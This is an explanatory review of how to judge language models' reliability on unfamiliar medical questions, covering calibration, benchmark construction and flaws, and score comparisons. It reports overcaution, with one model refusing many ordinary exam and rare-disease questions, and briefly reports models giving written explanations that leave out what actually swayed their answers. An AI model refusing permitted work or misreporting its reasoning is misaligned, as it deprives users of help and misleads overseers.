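# Judging how reliable language models are on unfamiliar expert medical questions

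## What reliability means for a medical question the model has not met

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers a question by continuing it. Researchers have judged these models' medical ability mainly by multiple-choice questions from licensing and entrance exams, and the top models now score above 90% on the best-known set. These scores do not show how well a model will answer a hard clinical question unlike those in its training data, or whether people can trust the confidence that comes with its answer, and reliability on a medical question covers both.

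Suppose two models each answer 100 hard clinical questions, and each gets 70 right. Both also state their confidence in each answer, as a probability that it is right. Model A gives 95% for its 70 right answers and 20% for its 30 wrong ones. Model B gives 90% for every answer. A hospital lets staff use any answer with a confidence above 80% and requires them to send the other questions to a specialist. With model A, staff use 70 answers, all of them right, and send 30 questions to the specialist. With model B, staff use all 100 answers, including the 30 wrong ones, and send no questions to the specialist.

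Accuracy is 70% in both cases because it measures only how many answers are right, not how confident the model was in them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. The paper divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. Its experiments are not medical, but predictability, which model A has and model B lacks, applies directly to question answering.

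### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Model B is badly calibrated because it states 90% confidence but only 70% of its answers are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. Model A discriminates perfectly, while model B doesn't discriminate at all.

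Fixing a model's calibration does not fix its discrimination, or vice versa. If an engineer adjusts model B to report 70% on every answer, its calibration becomes perfect, but the hospital still cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a general caution about constant confidence. Conversely, a model that reported 52% on every right answer and 51% on every wrong one would discriminate perfectly, but nobody reading "52%" would guess that the answer was sure to be right.

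Real models can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten openly available models on 1,810 exam and practice questions from eleven clinical specialties. Their main confidence signal was the agreement among ten repeated answers to the same question. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best discrimination but some of the worst calibration. Accuracy was not a reliable guide to calibration either. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at about 85%, was clearly better calibrated.

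Poor calibration is usually the easier fault to repair, because an engineer can rescale the confidence numbers using questions with known answers. But Lin and colleagues note that those questions have to resemble the ones the model will answer in use. Model B always gives 90% confidence, so it looks perfectly calibrated on an exam where it gets 90% right. On the hard questions it is overconfident by 20 points, although its behaviour has not changed. Generalisation means how well performance carries over from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones, and here it has to cover the confidence as well as the answers.

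### The familiar questions

Three public benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of questions with an answer key, supply most of the familiar material.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected the MedQA questions from medical licensing exams and mock tests. The English part has 12,723 four-option questions, 1,273 of them set aside for testing. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination.

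*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests, across 21 subjects. The questions average about 13 words and often depend on a single fact.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research questions from the titles of biomedical papers and pairs each with the paper's abstract, minus its conclusion. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe. Annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 of the questions, and a single person working from the same shortened abstracts answered 78% correctly.

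PubMedQA therefore tests how well a model reads supplied evidence, while the other two sets test what it has already learned. In 2020, the best system Jin, Pan and colleagues tried scored 36.7% on the English MedQA questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen recent models, and the best score on those questions was 94.7%, against 87% for human experts. The best scores were 83.8% on MedMCQA, below the experts' 90%, and 81.6% on PubMedQA, slightly above the experts' 78%. All three sets have been on the public internet for years, so any current model may have trained on them. Sets such as MedXpertQA, which tests specialist knowledge, are harder, but their questions can still be familiar to a model.

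### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A question can be new to a model in its wording, in its format or in its medical content.

An unseen question on a known subject might be a newly written case of heart failure, where the training data cover heart failure well but don't include this patient. The right test compares a model's scores on new questions and on old public ones of the same difficulty. A lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had partly memorised the old ones. Difficulty is hard to match, though. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiments, every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a set of board-preparation cases posted online since April 2022, than on MedQA. Harder cases explain this gap at least as well as memorised MedQA questions do, because the models came out between 2024 and 2026 and could have been trained on the MedBullets cases too.

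A question can cover familiar medicine in an unfamiliar format. The evaluator should then ask the same questions in both the familiar and the unfamiliar format, so that any difference in results comes from the format. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test that replaces the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options altogether, and mean accuracy across twelve models on MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

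Unfamiliarity may not explain all of that 31-point fall. A model that could answer 51% of the questions unaided and picked at random from four options on the rest would score about 63%, so blind guessing could account for some 12 points. The remaining 19 or so presumably come from recognising an answer the model could not produce unaided, or from ruling out bad options. A doctor treating a patient has no list of four options, so the 51% score is more relevant to clinical use.

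The third case is content outside what the model knows, such as a revised guideline, a very rare disease or a hospital's own protocol. Asking about material that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, tests this less well than one would expect. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about points on which a newer guideline differs from an older one. Accuracy declined gradually with the year of the newer guideline, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent advice has appeared in fewer texts than older advice, so a model can be weak on it well before the cutoff.

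New documents can also repeat old content. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) includes a manual check of 20 cases involving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and guidelines published after it. The model could often follow the new guideline because the recommendation was carried over from an earlier edition or because existing evidence already supported it. A recent publication date is therefore weak evidence that a question is new to the model, and someone has to check that the answer itself has changed.

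Very low scores need checking too. The ten models in Testoni and Calixto's study scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. The same models scored between 67% and 93% in clinical psychology. They may lack knowledge of speech and language pathology, but models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rarely do equally badly, and a faulty answer key would also produce similarly low scores across models.

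When a model really lacks the knowledge a question requires, a right answer is partly luck, so it is more useful to measure whether the model signals that it does not know. Guan and colleagues included an "I don't know" option, which GPT-4o chose for 37% of questions and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, never chose. GPT-4.1 answered 71% of all questions correctly, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. Excluding "I don't know" and invalid replies, however, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 78%. GPT-4o may have skipped the harder questions, which is what a hospital would want. Such caution is not the rule. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that models of an earlier generation were poor at recognising the limits of their medical knowledge.

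A model may not fully apply new medical evidence even when the evidence is supplied with the question. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave fourteen models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but carried it fully into its own recommendation in only 77.9%. Most of the incomplete answers were not dangerous, since 91.6% of all its recommendations were clinically correct.

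Mixing the three kinds in one test makes a bad result hard to use. If a model fails a new, open-ended question about a new guideline, nobody can tell whether to discount its exam scores, change how staff put questions to it, or give it the guideline. Questions that lack a necessary fact, such as a potassium level, belong in a separate group. Medical knowledge alone can't settle them, so the right response is to ask for the missing value.

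### How a language model produces an answer

Any confidence signal must come from the process that produces the answer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a drug name such as hydrochlorothiazide usually takes several. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recalculates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the list for "murmur" can come to reflect that the murmur is diastolic and the patient is 65. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

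After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These output probabilities add up to 1. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the letter B a probability of 0.80, that number is a natural candidate for its confidence. Free-text answers are harder to interpret because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model might give a probability of 0.45 to an answer that begins "heart attack" and 0.40 to one that begins "myocardial infarction". Neither probability is high, but both answers name the same diagnosis, and their combined probability is 0.85. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty should be attached to meanings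 rather than to particular strings of words.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning token by token, as they do the answer, and each token affects what follows, so the reasoning can change the answer. It is less dependable as a record of how the model reached that answer. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a feature of the prompt swayed the answer, but the written explanation gave a plausible reason that left the feature out. The confidence a model states in words comes from a similar process, so it needs checking against results before anyone relies on it.

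### What an outsider can see

A closed model runs on its developer's servers. The user sends text and receives text, sometimes with probabilities for some of the output tokens, but cannot see the hidden states. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that define the layers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and record every probability and hidden state.

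The methods an evaluator can use depend on their access to the model. Asking a model for its confidence, or comparing its repeated answers, requires only text. Methods based on likelihood require the output probabilities, and methods that read hidden states require the weights. Much of what researchers know about internal signals therefore comes from open-weight models, often small ones, and may not hold for the largest closed systems.

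Closed models are also harder to identify precisely. Two of the strongest in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, are of undisclosed size. Providers also update the models they host without notice, so the researchers logged the exact model identifier and time of every request. A hospital can keep an open-weight model unchanged and run it on site without sending patient data elsewhere. On exam questions, an open-weight model can be only slightly less accurate. MedGemma 27B, Google's open-weight medical model, got 92.0% on MedQA, within three points of the best closed models. But when the answer options were removed, its score fell by 37.6 points, more than any of the general-purpose models' scores.

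Developers who release a model's weights do not usually release its training data. An evaluator can therefore seldom look up whether a question was in the training text, for open-weight or closed models, and has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

An evaluator therefore starts by choosing questions that resemble the intended use, then checks whether they are unfamiliar to the model and in which of the three senses. This check comes before measuring accuracy and confidence because memorised questions would make both look better than they are. The evaluator then adds other signals, such as disagreement among repeated answers and, where the weights are available, measurements from inside the network. The last step is to decide which questions the model may answer, which go to a person, and how high the confidence must be before staff act on an answer.

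## Choosing the questions: licensing exams and specialist-level sets

To test how a model behaves on hard clinical questions, an evaluator needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Licensing exams no longer supply many. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave the 1,273 MedQA test questions to four models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 94.3% right, the later Opus 4.8 got 95.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 96.0%. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, refused 17% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each score could vary by chance in a test of this length, all overlap.

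The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison were just as hard to tell apart, because their intervals overlapped on every benchmark, including MedBullets, the hardest of the exam-style sets. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider the claim of expert-level performance firm only on MedQA. Models can still improve somewhat on MedMCQA, but its short factual questions are a poor measure of clinical reasoning.

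A model with 96% accuracy gives about 50 wrong answers on the MedQA test. That is a small sample for judging whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and some of the 50 are marked wrong because of flaws in the test itself.

### Faulty questions in MedQA

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) checked how many of one model's errors were genuine. They ran o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the MedQA test questions, and it missed 63. They then found each missed question in its source question bank (Medbullets, AMBOSS or Lecturio) and compared the bank's current version with the MedQA copy.

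Fourteen of the 63 questions had lost a figure needed to answer them. One refers to a pressure-volume loop that is not there. Another describes a woman with burning pain behind the breastbone and a chronic cough. The original question included a CT scan showing lung fibrosis, but the MedQA version never mentions the scan, so readers could not tell that anything is missing.

Another twelve questions were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. One describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur, and the answer key gives a deletion on chromosome 22 as the cause. The corrected version adds that the baby has tetany, a muscle spasm caused by low calcium. Without that detail, exposure to alcohol in the womb is also a reasonable answer.

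That leaves 37 genuine errors, so faulty questions caused 41% of o1's apparent mistakes. Excluding those 26 questions raises its score from 95.0% to 97.0%. Most of the genuine errors were clinical. In eleven, o1 gave too much weight to a minor finding or too little to an important one, and in another eleven it made a poor treatment decision.

The 26 faulty questions are 2% of the test set, and the true share is probably higher. Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 missed, and o1 may have answered other faulty questions correctly by luck or because it had seen them in training. They did not audit MedMCQA, whose questions come from many websites and books, so there is no single maintained source to check them against. On MedQA, a model that answered every sound question correctly and missed these 26 would score 98.0%, and the best current models are within two points of that.

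A faulty question can still show whether a model catches errors that a careful reader would object to. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem in any of the 26. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, identified five missing figures and one ambiguity. Confidently interpreting a figure it was not given is a real fault in a model, but an accuracy score does not record it properly.

### Building a harder set

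The best-known expert-level set is *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which kept 4,460 of an initial 37,543 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the two American medical licensing exams, USMLE and COMLEX-USA, and from the exams of 17 American specialty boards, the bodies that certify specialists. Questions with images also came from radiology exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The text and image sets differ enough that their scores are not interchangeable.

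| Stage | Text questions | Image questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 26,675 | 10,868 | 37,543 |
| After removing questions easy for people | 5,013 | 5,133 | 10,146 |
| After removing questions easy for AI models | 2,612 | 2,125 | 4,737 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 2,578 | 2,105 | 4,683 |
| After physicians' review | 2,455 | 2,005 | 4,460 |

To find the questions that were easy for people, Zuo and colleagues used records of how exam candidates had answered them. They computed a Brier score for each question, treating the candidates' choices as if they were a forecast:

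B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here the sum runs over all N options, pᵢ is the share of candidates who chose option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A low score means most candidates chose the correct option, so the question is easy.

If 70% of candidates choose the correct option out of four and 10% choose each of the others, the Brier score is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.03. On a harder question, 30% choose the correct option, 50% choose one wrong option, and 10% choose each of the other two. The score is (0.7² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.19. If the 70% who are wrong split evenly among the three wrong options instead, the score is 0.16. So among questions with the same share of correct answers, the Brier score is higher for those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

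The cut-off for keeping a question ranged from the 3rd to the 25th percentile of all Brier scores, depending on how difficult medical experts had rated the question. If the percentiles were counted from the easy end, this step would have removed at most a quarter of the questions, but it removed 73%. Presumably they were counted from the hard end, or additional sampling removed the rest. About 17% of the questions lacked the necessary data and skipped this filter.

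The AI filter used eight models, five for each type of question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, attempted both text and image questions. Three small open-weight models attempted the text questions, and three others attempted the image questions. Each small model answered each question four times, and Zuo and colleagues removed any question that at least one small model got right all four times. They kept the questions that every model got wrong. They do not make clear what happened to questions that some models got right some of the time.

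The paper is also inconsistent about which filter came first. The method section puts the AI filter first, while the introduction and the paper's Table 1 put the human filter first. The counts above follow Table 1. The order could affect which questions were kept if Zuo and colleagues calculated the percentiles only on the questions left after the first filter.

They then removed 54 near-duplicates and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword the questions, so that models could not rely on recognising text from their training data. The two models also replaced weak wrong options with more plausible ones. Text questions now have ten options, so blind guessing scores 10%. Image questions have five, because the options often depend on the picture and are harder to invent.

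Finally, licensed physicians reviewed every question, removing 223 and correcting many more. The most common fault in the text set was an answer option that did not fit its question (399 of 2,578 questions). In the image set, it was inconsistent information (217 of 2,105). Language models can evidently damage questions when they reword them, and the benchmark depends heavily on this review.

### Scores since 2025

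At launch, o1 had the best score on the text set, 44.7%. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 37.8% and GPT-4o scored 30.4%. To save money, Zuo and colleagues tested o1 on only a tenth of the questions, about 245, so its score has a margin of error of about six points.

Scores have since risen substantially. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on the text set. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Sage-Med* (November 2026) compares the lab's own medical model with 77 others, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol. VentureBeat reported that Meta's Muse Spark model scored 78.4% on the image set in Meta's own testing. The data company Mercor has published image-set scores for several newer models.

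| Model | Text set (%) | Image set (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 42.8 | Zuo and colleagues |
| o1 (a tenth of the questions) | 44.7 | 56.3 | Zuo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4 | 55.4 | *Sage-Med* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | – | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 64.8 | Meta, in VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.7 | – | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 54.6 | – | Okonkwo and colleagues |
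| Claude Fable 5 | 57.7 | – | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.7 | – | *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.2 | – | *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* |
| Muse Spark | – | 78.4 | Meta, in VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 79.5 | Mercor |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 79.8 | Mercor |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 83.5 | Mercor |
| GPT-6.2-Sol | 61.3 | 88.2 | *Sage-Med* |

Comparisons between models are only safe within a single study. Claude Opus 4.6 has two scores on the image set that differ by nine points, and two on the text set that differ by five. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta ran Claude at its highest reasoning effort and reported the better of its own result and the developer's. Okonkwo and colleagues turned extended reasoning off. These choices could explain why GPT-5 and the Claude models are so far behind Gemini 3 Pro on the text set, but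 the table doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

Scores on the two sets are not comparable with each other either. The image set has fewer options, and Zuo and colleagues filtered it less strictly. In *Sage-Med*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10 points higher on the image set than on the text set, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 16 points higher. GPT-6.2-Sol's gap of 27 points is unusually large, and the way the laboratory ran or marked the text questions may have lowered its text score.

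Some sources combine both sets into one score, which can hide large differences. Google's combined scores are 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If these weight every question equally, Pro got about 70% of the image questions right and Flash about 79%. Flash would then be nine points better on images and ten points worse on text, though the combined scores are less than two points apart.

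Claude Fable 5 refused 12% of the text questions, so its score is 57.7% if refusals are counted as wrong and 66.1% if they are excluded. The refusals do not follow question difficulty. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed or refused, the other three models all answered the same 215 correctly. Most of its MedQA refusals were on basic-science questions.

### What filtering by model failure does

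When a benchmark excludes the questions that a model can answer, that model's score falls automatically. In the MedQA audit, for example, o1 scores zero by definition on the 37 sound questions it missed. Liu and colleagues gave the same questions to other models, and DeepSeek-R1 got 38% right, GPT-4.5 41% and o3-mini 49%. DeepSeek-R1 gets about 92% on the whole of MedQA, so questions that one model misses are much harder than average for others too, though they are still hardest for the model whose mistakes were used to select them.

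GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both helped filter and reword the questions in MedXpertQA, and were then tested on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.3% on the text set. GPT-4o, in a slightly later version than the one used in the filter, scored 30.4%, the best of any model that did not reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3, which was not used in the filter, scored 24.2%. The filter did not push the models used in it to the bottom of the ranking, but these scores don't show how well those models would have done on questions chosen without them.

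Later models are probably less affected, since they can answer many questions that the models of 2024 got wrong. A new model may still share some of its predecessor's gaps if both were trained on similar data. Evaluators who want to compare developers fairly should therefore add hard questions that were chosen without using any model.

Filtering can also make a model look overconfident. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 100 answers at 80% confidence and get 80 right. If a filter removes 60 of the questions the model got right and none it got wrong, 40 questions remain, of which the model answered 20 correctly. Its accuracy is now 50%, but its confidence is still 80%. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions and weaker for models that make different mistakes. Overconfidence on a set like MedXpertQA is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't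 measure how overconfident the model will be in a clinic.

A question with a wrong answer key also looks like a hard question, because good candidates and good models both fail it, so both filters tend to keep it. As a worst case, suppose that 2% of the 37,543 collected questions had a wrong key and that all of these passed both filters. They would have made up 16% of the 4,737 questions that remained. The physicians will have caught some of them, but the number they missed is unknown. Zuo and colleagues do not release the sources of individual questions, to keep models from training on them, so outsiders would struggle to use Liu and colleagues' method of checking each question against its original.

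### Who the human score describes

Zuo and colleagues report human scores of 42.6% on the text set and 45.5% on the image set. They label these scores "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", but the scores came from senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. Many of the questions come from specialty board exams, which doctors take after years of further training. A model that scores 78% does much better than these candidates, but that does not show it is better than a cardiologist on the cardiology questions.

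The candidates also answered the original questions, without the rewording and extra options. Zuo and colleagues expect the changes to have had little effect on people because the clinical content stayed the same. This seems optimistic for the text set. If the originals had five options and candidates guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, a score of 42.6% would mean that they knew about 28% of the answers. With ten options, the same candidates would score about 35%. More plausible wrong options might also mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

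The human filter also affects the human score. Zuo and colleagues removed questions that most candidates had answered correctly, then used the same candidates' answers to calculate the score. Many questions have at least 500 responses, so chance probably has little effect on the result for any one question. But the questions were chosen partly because candidates did badly on them, so the human score of 42.6% is a poor guide to how candidates do on a normal exam.

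A hospital that wants to know whether a model can match its specialists would have to test those specialists on the final version of the questions in their own field. Their results on a few hundred questions in one specialty would be more useful to the hospital than the published baseline.

### American questions

Nearly all of MedXpertQA's sources are American, though one exception is a European radiology exam. Zuo and colleagues note that the set mainly reflects medical practice in the United States. Recommended drugs, screening ages and referral rules differ between countries, so an answer that is right in the United States can be wrong in Kenya or the United Kingdom. A high score may therefore partly measure how well a model knows American guidelines.

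Google's figures suggest that model rankings may differ on questions from other countries. Gemini 3 Pro is ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on both MedQA and the MedXpertQA text set, but on AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions from African countries, Flash scored 88% and Pro 76%. This evidence is weak because all six AfriMed-QA scores in the report are multiples of four, which suggests a sample of only 25 questions. The 12-point gap would then be a difference of three questions.

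Outside the United States, an evaluator can ask local doctors to review the MedXpertQA questions in the relevant specialty and remove or correct those whose answers depend on American practice. Most questions about anatomy or drug mechanisms can stay as they are, but questions about the next step in treatment need closer review.

### Hard questions and unfamiliar questions

Harder questions separate models that score close together on licensing exams. In Google's tests, MedGemma 27B scored 85.3% on MedQA and Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1%, a gap of about ten points. On the MedXpertQA text set, they scored 21.8% and 78.2%, a gap of about 56 points. A hospital that compared the two on exam scores alone would underestimate how much they differ on harder questions.

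A harder set also produces more wrong answers to study. Even Gemini 3 Pro got about 530 text questions wrong, ten times as many as a model with 96% accuracy gets wrong on MedQA. With that many errors, an evaluator can test whether a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones and look for differences between specialties.

A lower score on MedXpertQA than on MedQA doesn't show that the questions are unfamiliar in the sense that matters for generalisation. The two sets differ in several ways, including subject matter, the number of options and how the questions were selected. The content may also be well within what the model has learned. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% on MedXpertQA's text set, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, scored 24.2%. R1's additional training was mainly in reasoning, not medicine, so V3 probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions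 it missed but failed to apply it.

In RareBench, a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases, the model receives a list of a patient's symptoms and must name ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with no options to choose from. The set is hard because of the diseases themselves and this open format, not because cases were selected for model failure. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 put the right disease first in 27% of cases and somewhere in its top ten in 57%. GPT-5 did so in 28% and 49%. Claude Fable 5 refused more than 99% of the cases, so its ability on them is unknown.

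A model may have seen even difficult questions in training. MedXpertQA's questions came from freely accessible sources, and the benchmark has been public since 2025. The rewording helps, and a leakage test on GPT-4o suggested a low risk, but that test did not cover models trained later. Developers also train on material that may resemble the benchmark without copying it. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), for example, Meta says it worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare health training data. That data may have improved the model's medical knowledge, its skill at this type of question, or both.

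Mercor has tried to test this with 200 new questions in the style of the image set. All five models it lists scored between 12 and 21 points lower on them than on the original set. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest on the original questions, with 83.5%, but got 62.7% on the new ones, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With only 200 questions, the order of the models is uncertain, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Memorisation of the original questions could explain them, but so could harder new questions, and Mercor's leaderboard doesn't compare the difficulty of the two sets. Giving physicians or exam candidates a mixture of old and new questions, without telling them which were which, would show whether the new ones are harder for people too.

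## Choosing the questions: clinicians' own queries and unfolding cases

A doctor's question about a patient doesn't come with answer options, so the model must come up with the diagnosis or treatment plan itself. Several answers may be acceptable (two antibiotics can work equally well, for example), and most good answers have more than one part. To mark them, a grader needs a rubric, a list of points an answer should include and errors it should avoid.

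Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a simple urinary tract infection. A rubric might award 5 points for a suitable antibiotic, 4 for a urine test and 1 for advice on when to come back, and deduct 5 for an opioid painkiller. An answer with the antibiotic and the urine test earns 9 of the 10 possible points, or 90%. Adding the opioid cuts that to 40%. An answer with only the urine test also gets 40%, but its fault is that it leaves the infection untreated. An evaluator therefore needs to know which points an answer lost as well as its total.

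### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it, and some of the conversations are synthetic. HealthBench Professional (2026) contains only clinicians' queries. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, OpenAI chose its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that physicians had with a model. The cases include questions about patient care, paperwork and medical research, and some are designed to lead the model into a mistake. A language model marks each answer against the case's rubric.

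Physicians' own written answers scored 43.7%. A physician writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, and the answer loses points for each omission, so the score does not mean that physicians got more than half of the cases wrong.

The highest scores come from developers testing their own systems. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which makes MDIA, a system in which several AI agents look up sources, reason and check one another's work. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model built on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6. OpenAI reports its newer scores in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

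| Answers from | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| Physicians | 43.7 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 54.0 | OpenAI |
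| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | OpenAI, in Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| MDIA | 62.7 | Cruz and Rey-Blanco |
| Cura 1T | 66.2 | *Cura 1T* |

These scores are not all calculated the same way. Longer answers tend to cover more of a rubric's points, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6% to 54.0%. The scoring formula in Cruz and Rey-Blanco's paper has no such adjustment. An earlier version of MDIA scored 61.7% with answers averaging 4,383 characters. If that score is unadjusted, OpenAI's method would reduce it to about 54.7%, moving it from above ChatGPT for Clinicians to below it. The final version gives shorter answers and would drop only to about 60.4%. OpenAI estimated the size of the adjustment from its own models, so it may not suit other developers'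 systems.

The choice of judge matters even more. At one stage of development, Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two language models mark MDIA, which scored 61.0% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.2% with an OpenAI model. MDIA runs on Gemini models, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own answers. Gemini may therefore have favoured MDIA, or the OpenAI judge may be stricter. Marking several developers' answers with both judges would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI has not released the answers from ChatGPT for Clinicians.

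A model's score can also depend on how much of the conversation the test software sends it. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician's last message is a follow-up, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. OpenAI's standard software sends only that last message, so the model gets the request for a table without the earlier question about the diet. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent the whole conversation, MDIA's score rose by 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with the other. All of the gain came from those 115 cases, so their average score must have risen by more than 20 points.

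*Cura 1T* reports that Kimi-K2.6 scored 50.3% before its medical training and lost most of the missing points for things it left out. Its best of several attempts at a question usually scored close to its average, which suggests that it made similar omissions each time. Training aimed largely at these omissions helped raise the score to 66.2%. Part of that gain may come from learning what usually earns points on rubrics, and we can't tell from the score alone how much comes from better medical advice.

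Scores for a single specialty are much less certain than the overall score. An early version of MDIA scored 74% in nephrology and 24% in ophthalmology, but the 525 cases cover more than 20 specialties, an average of at most about 25 cases each. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that a change that appeared to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases lowered it by 2.5 points on the full set.

### Exam questions and real queries put to the same systems

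A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* tested five systems on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench cases and 100 real queries from clinicians. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, three were general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The other two, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, are products for clinicians that search medical sources before they answer.

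EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on MedQA's exam questions with 97.4%, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT led with 88.0%, followed by Gemini with 79.3%, Claude with 77.0%, OpenEvidence with 62.6% and UpToDate with 61.3%. The gap between the best and worst scores was 9 points on MedQA and 27 on HealthBench.

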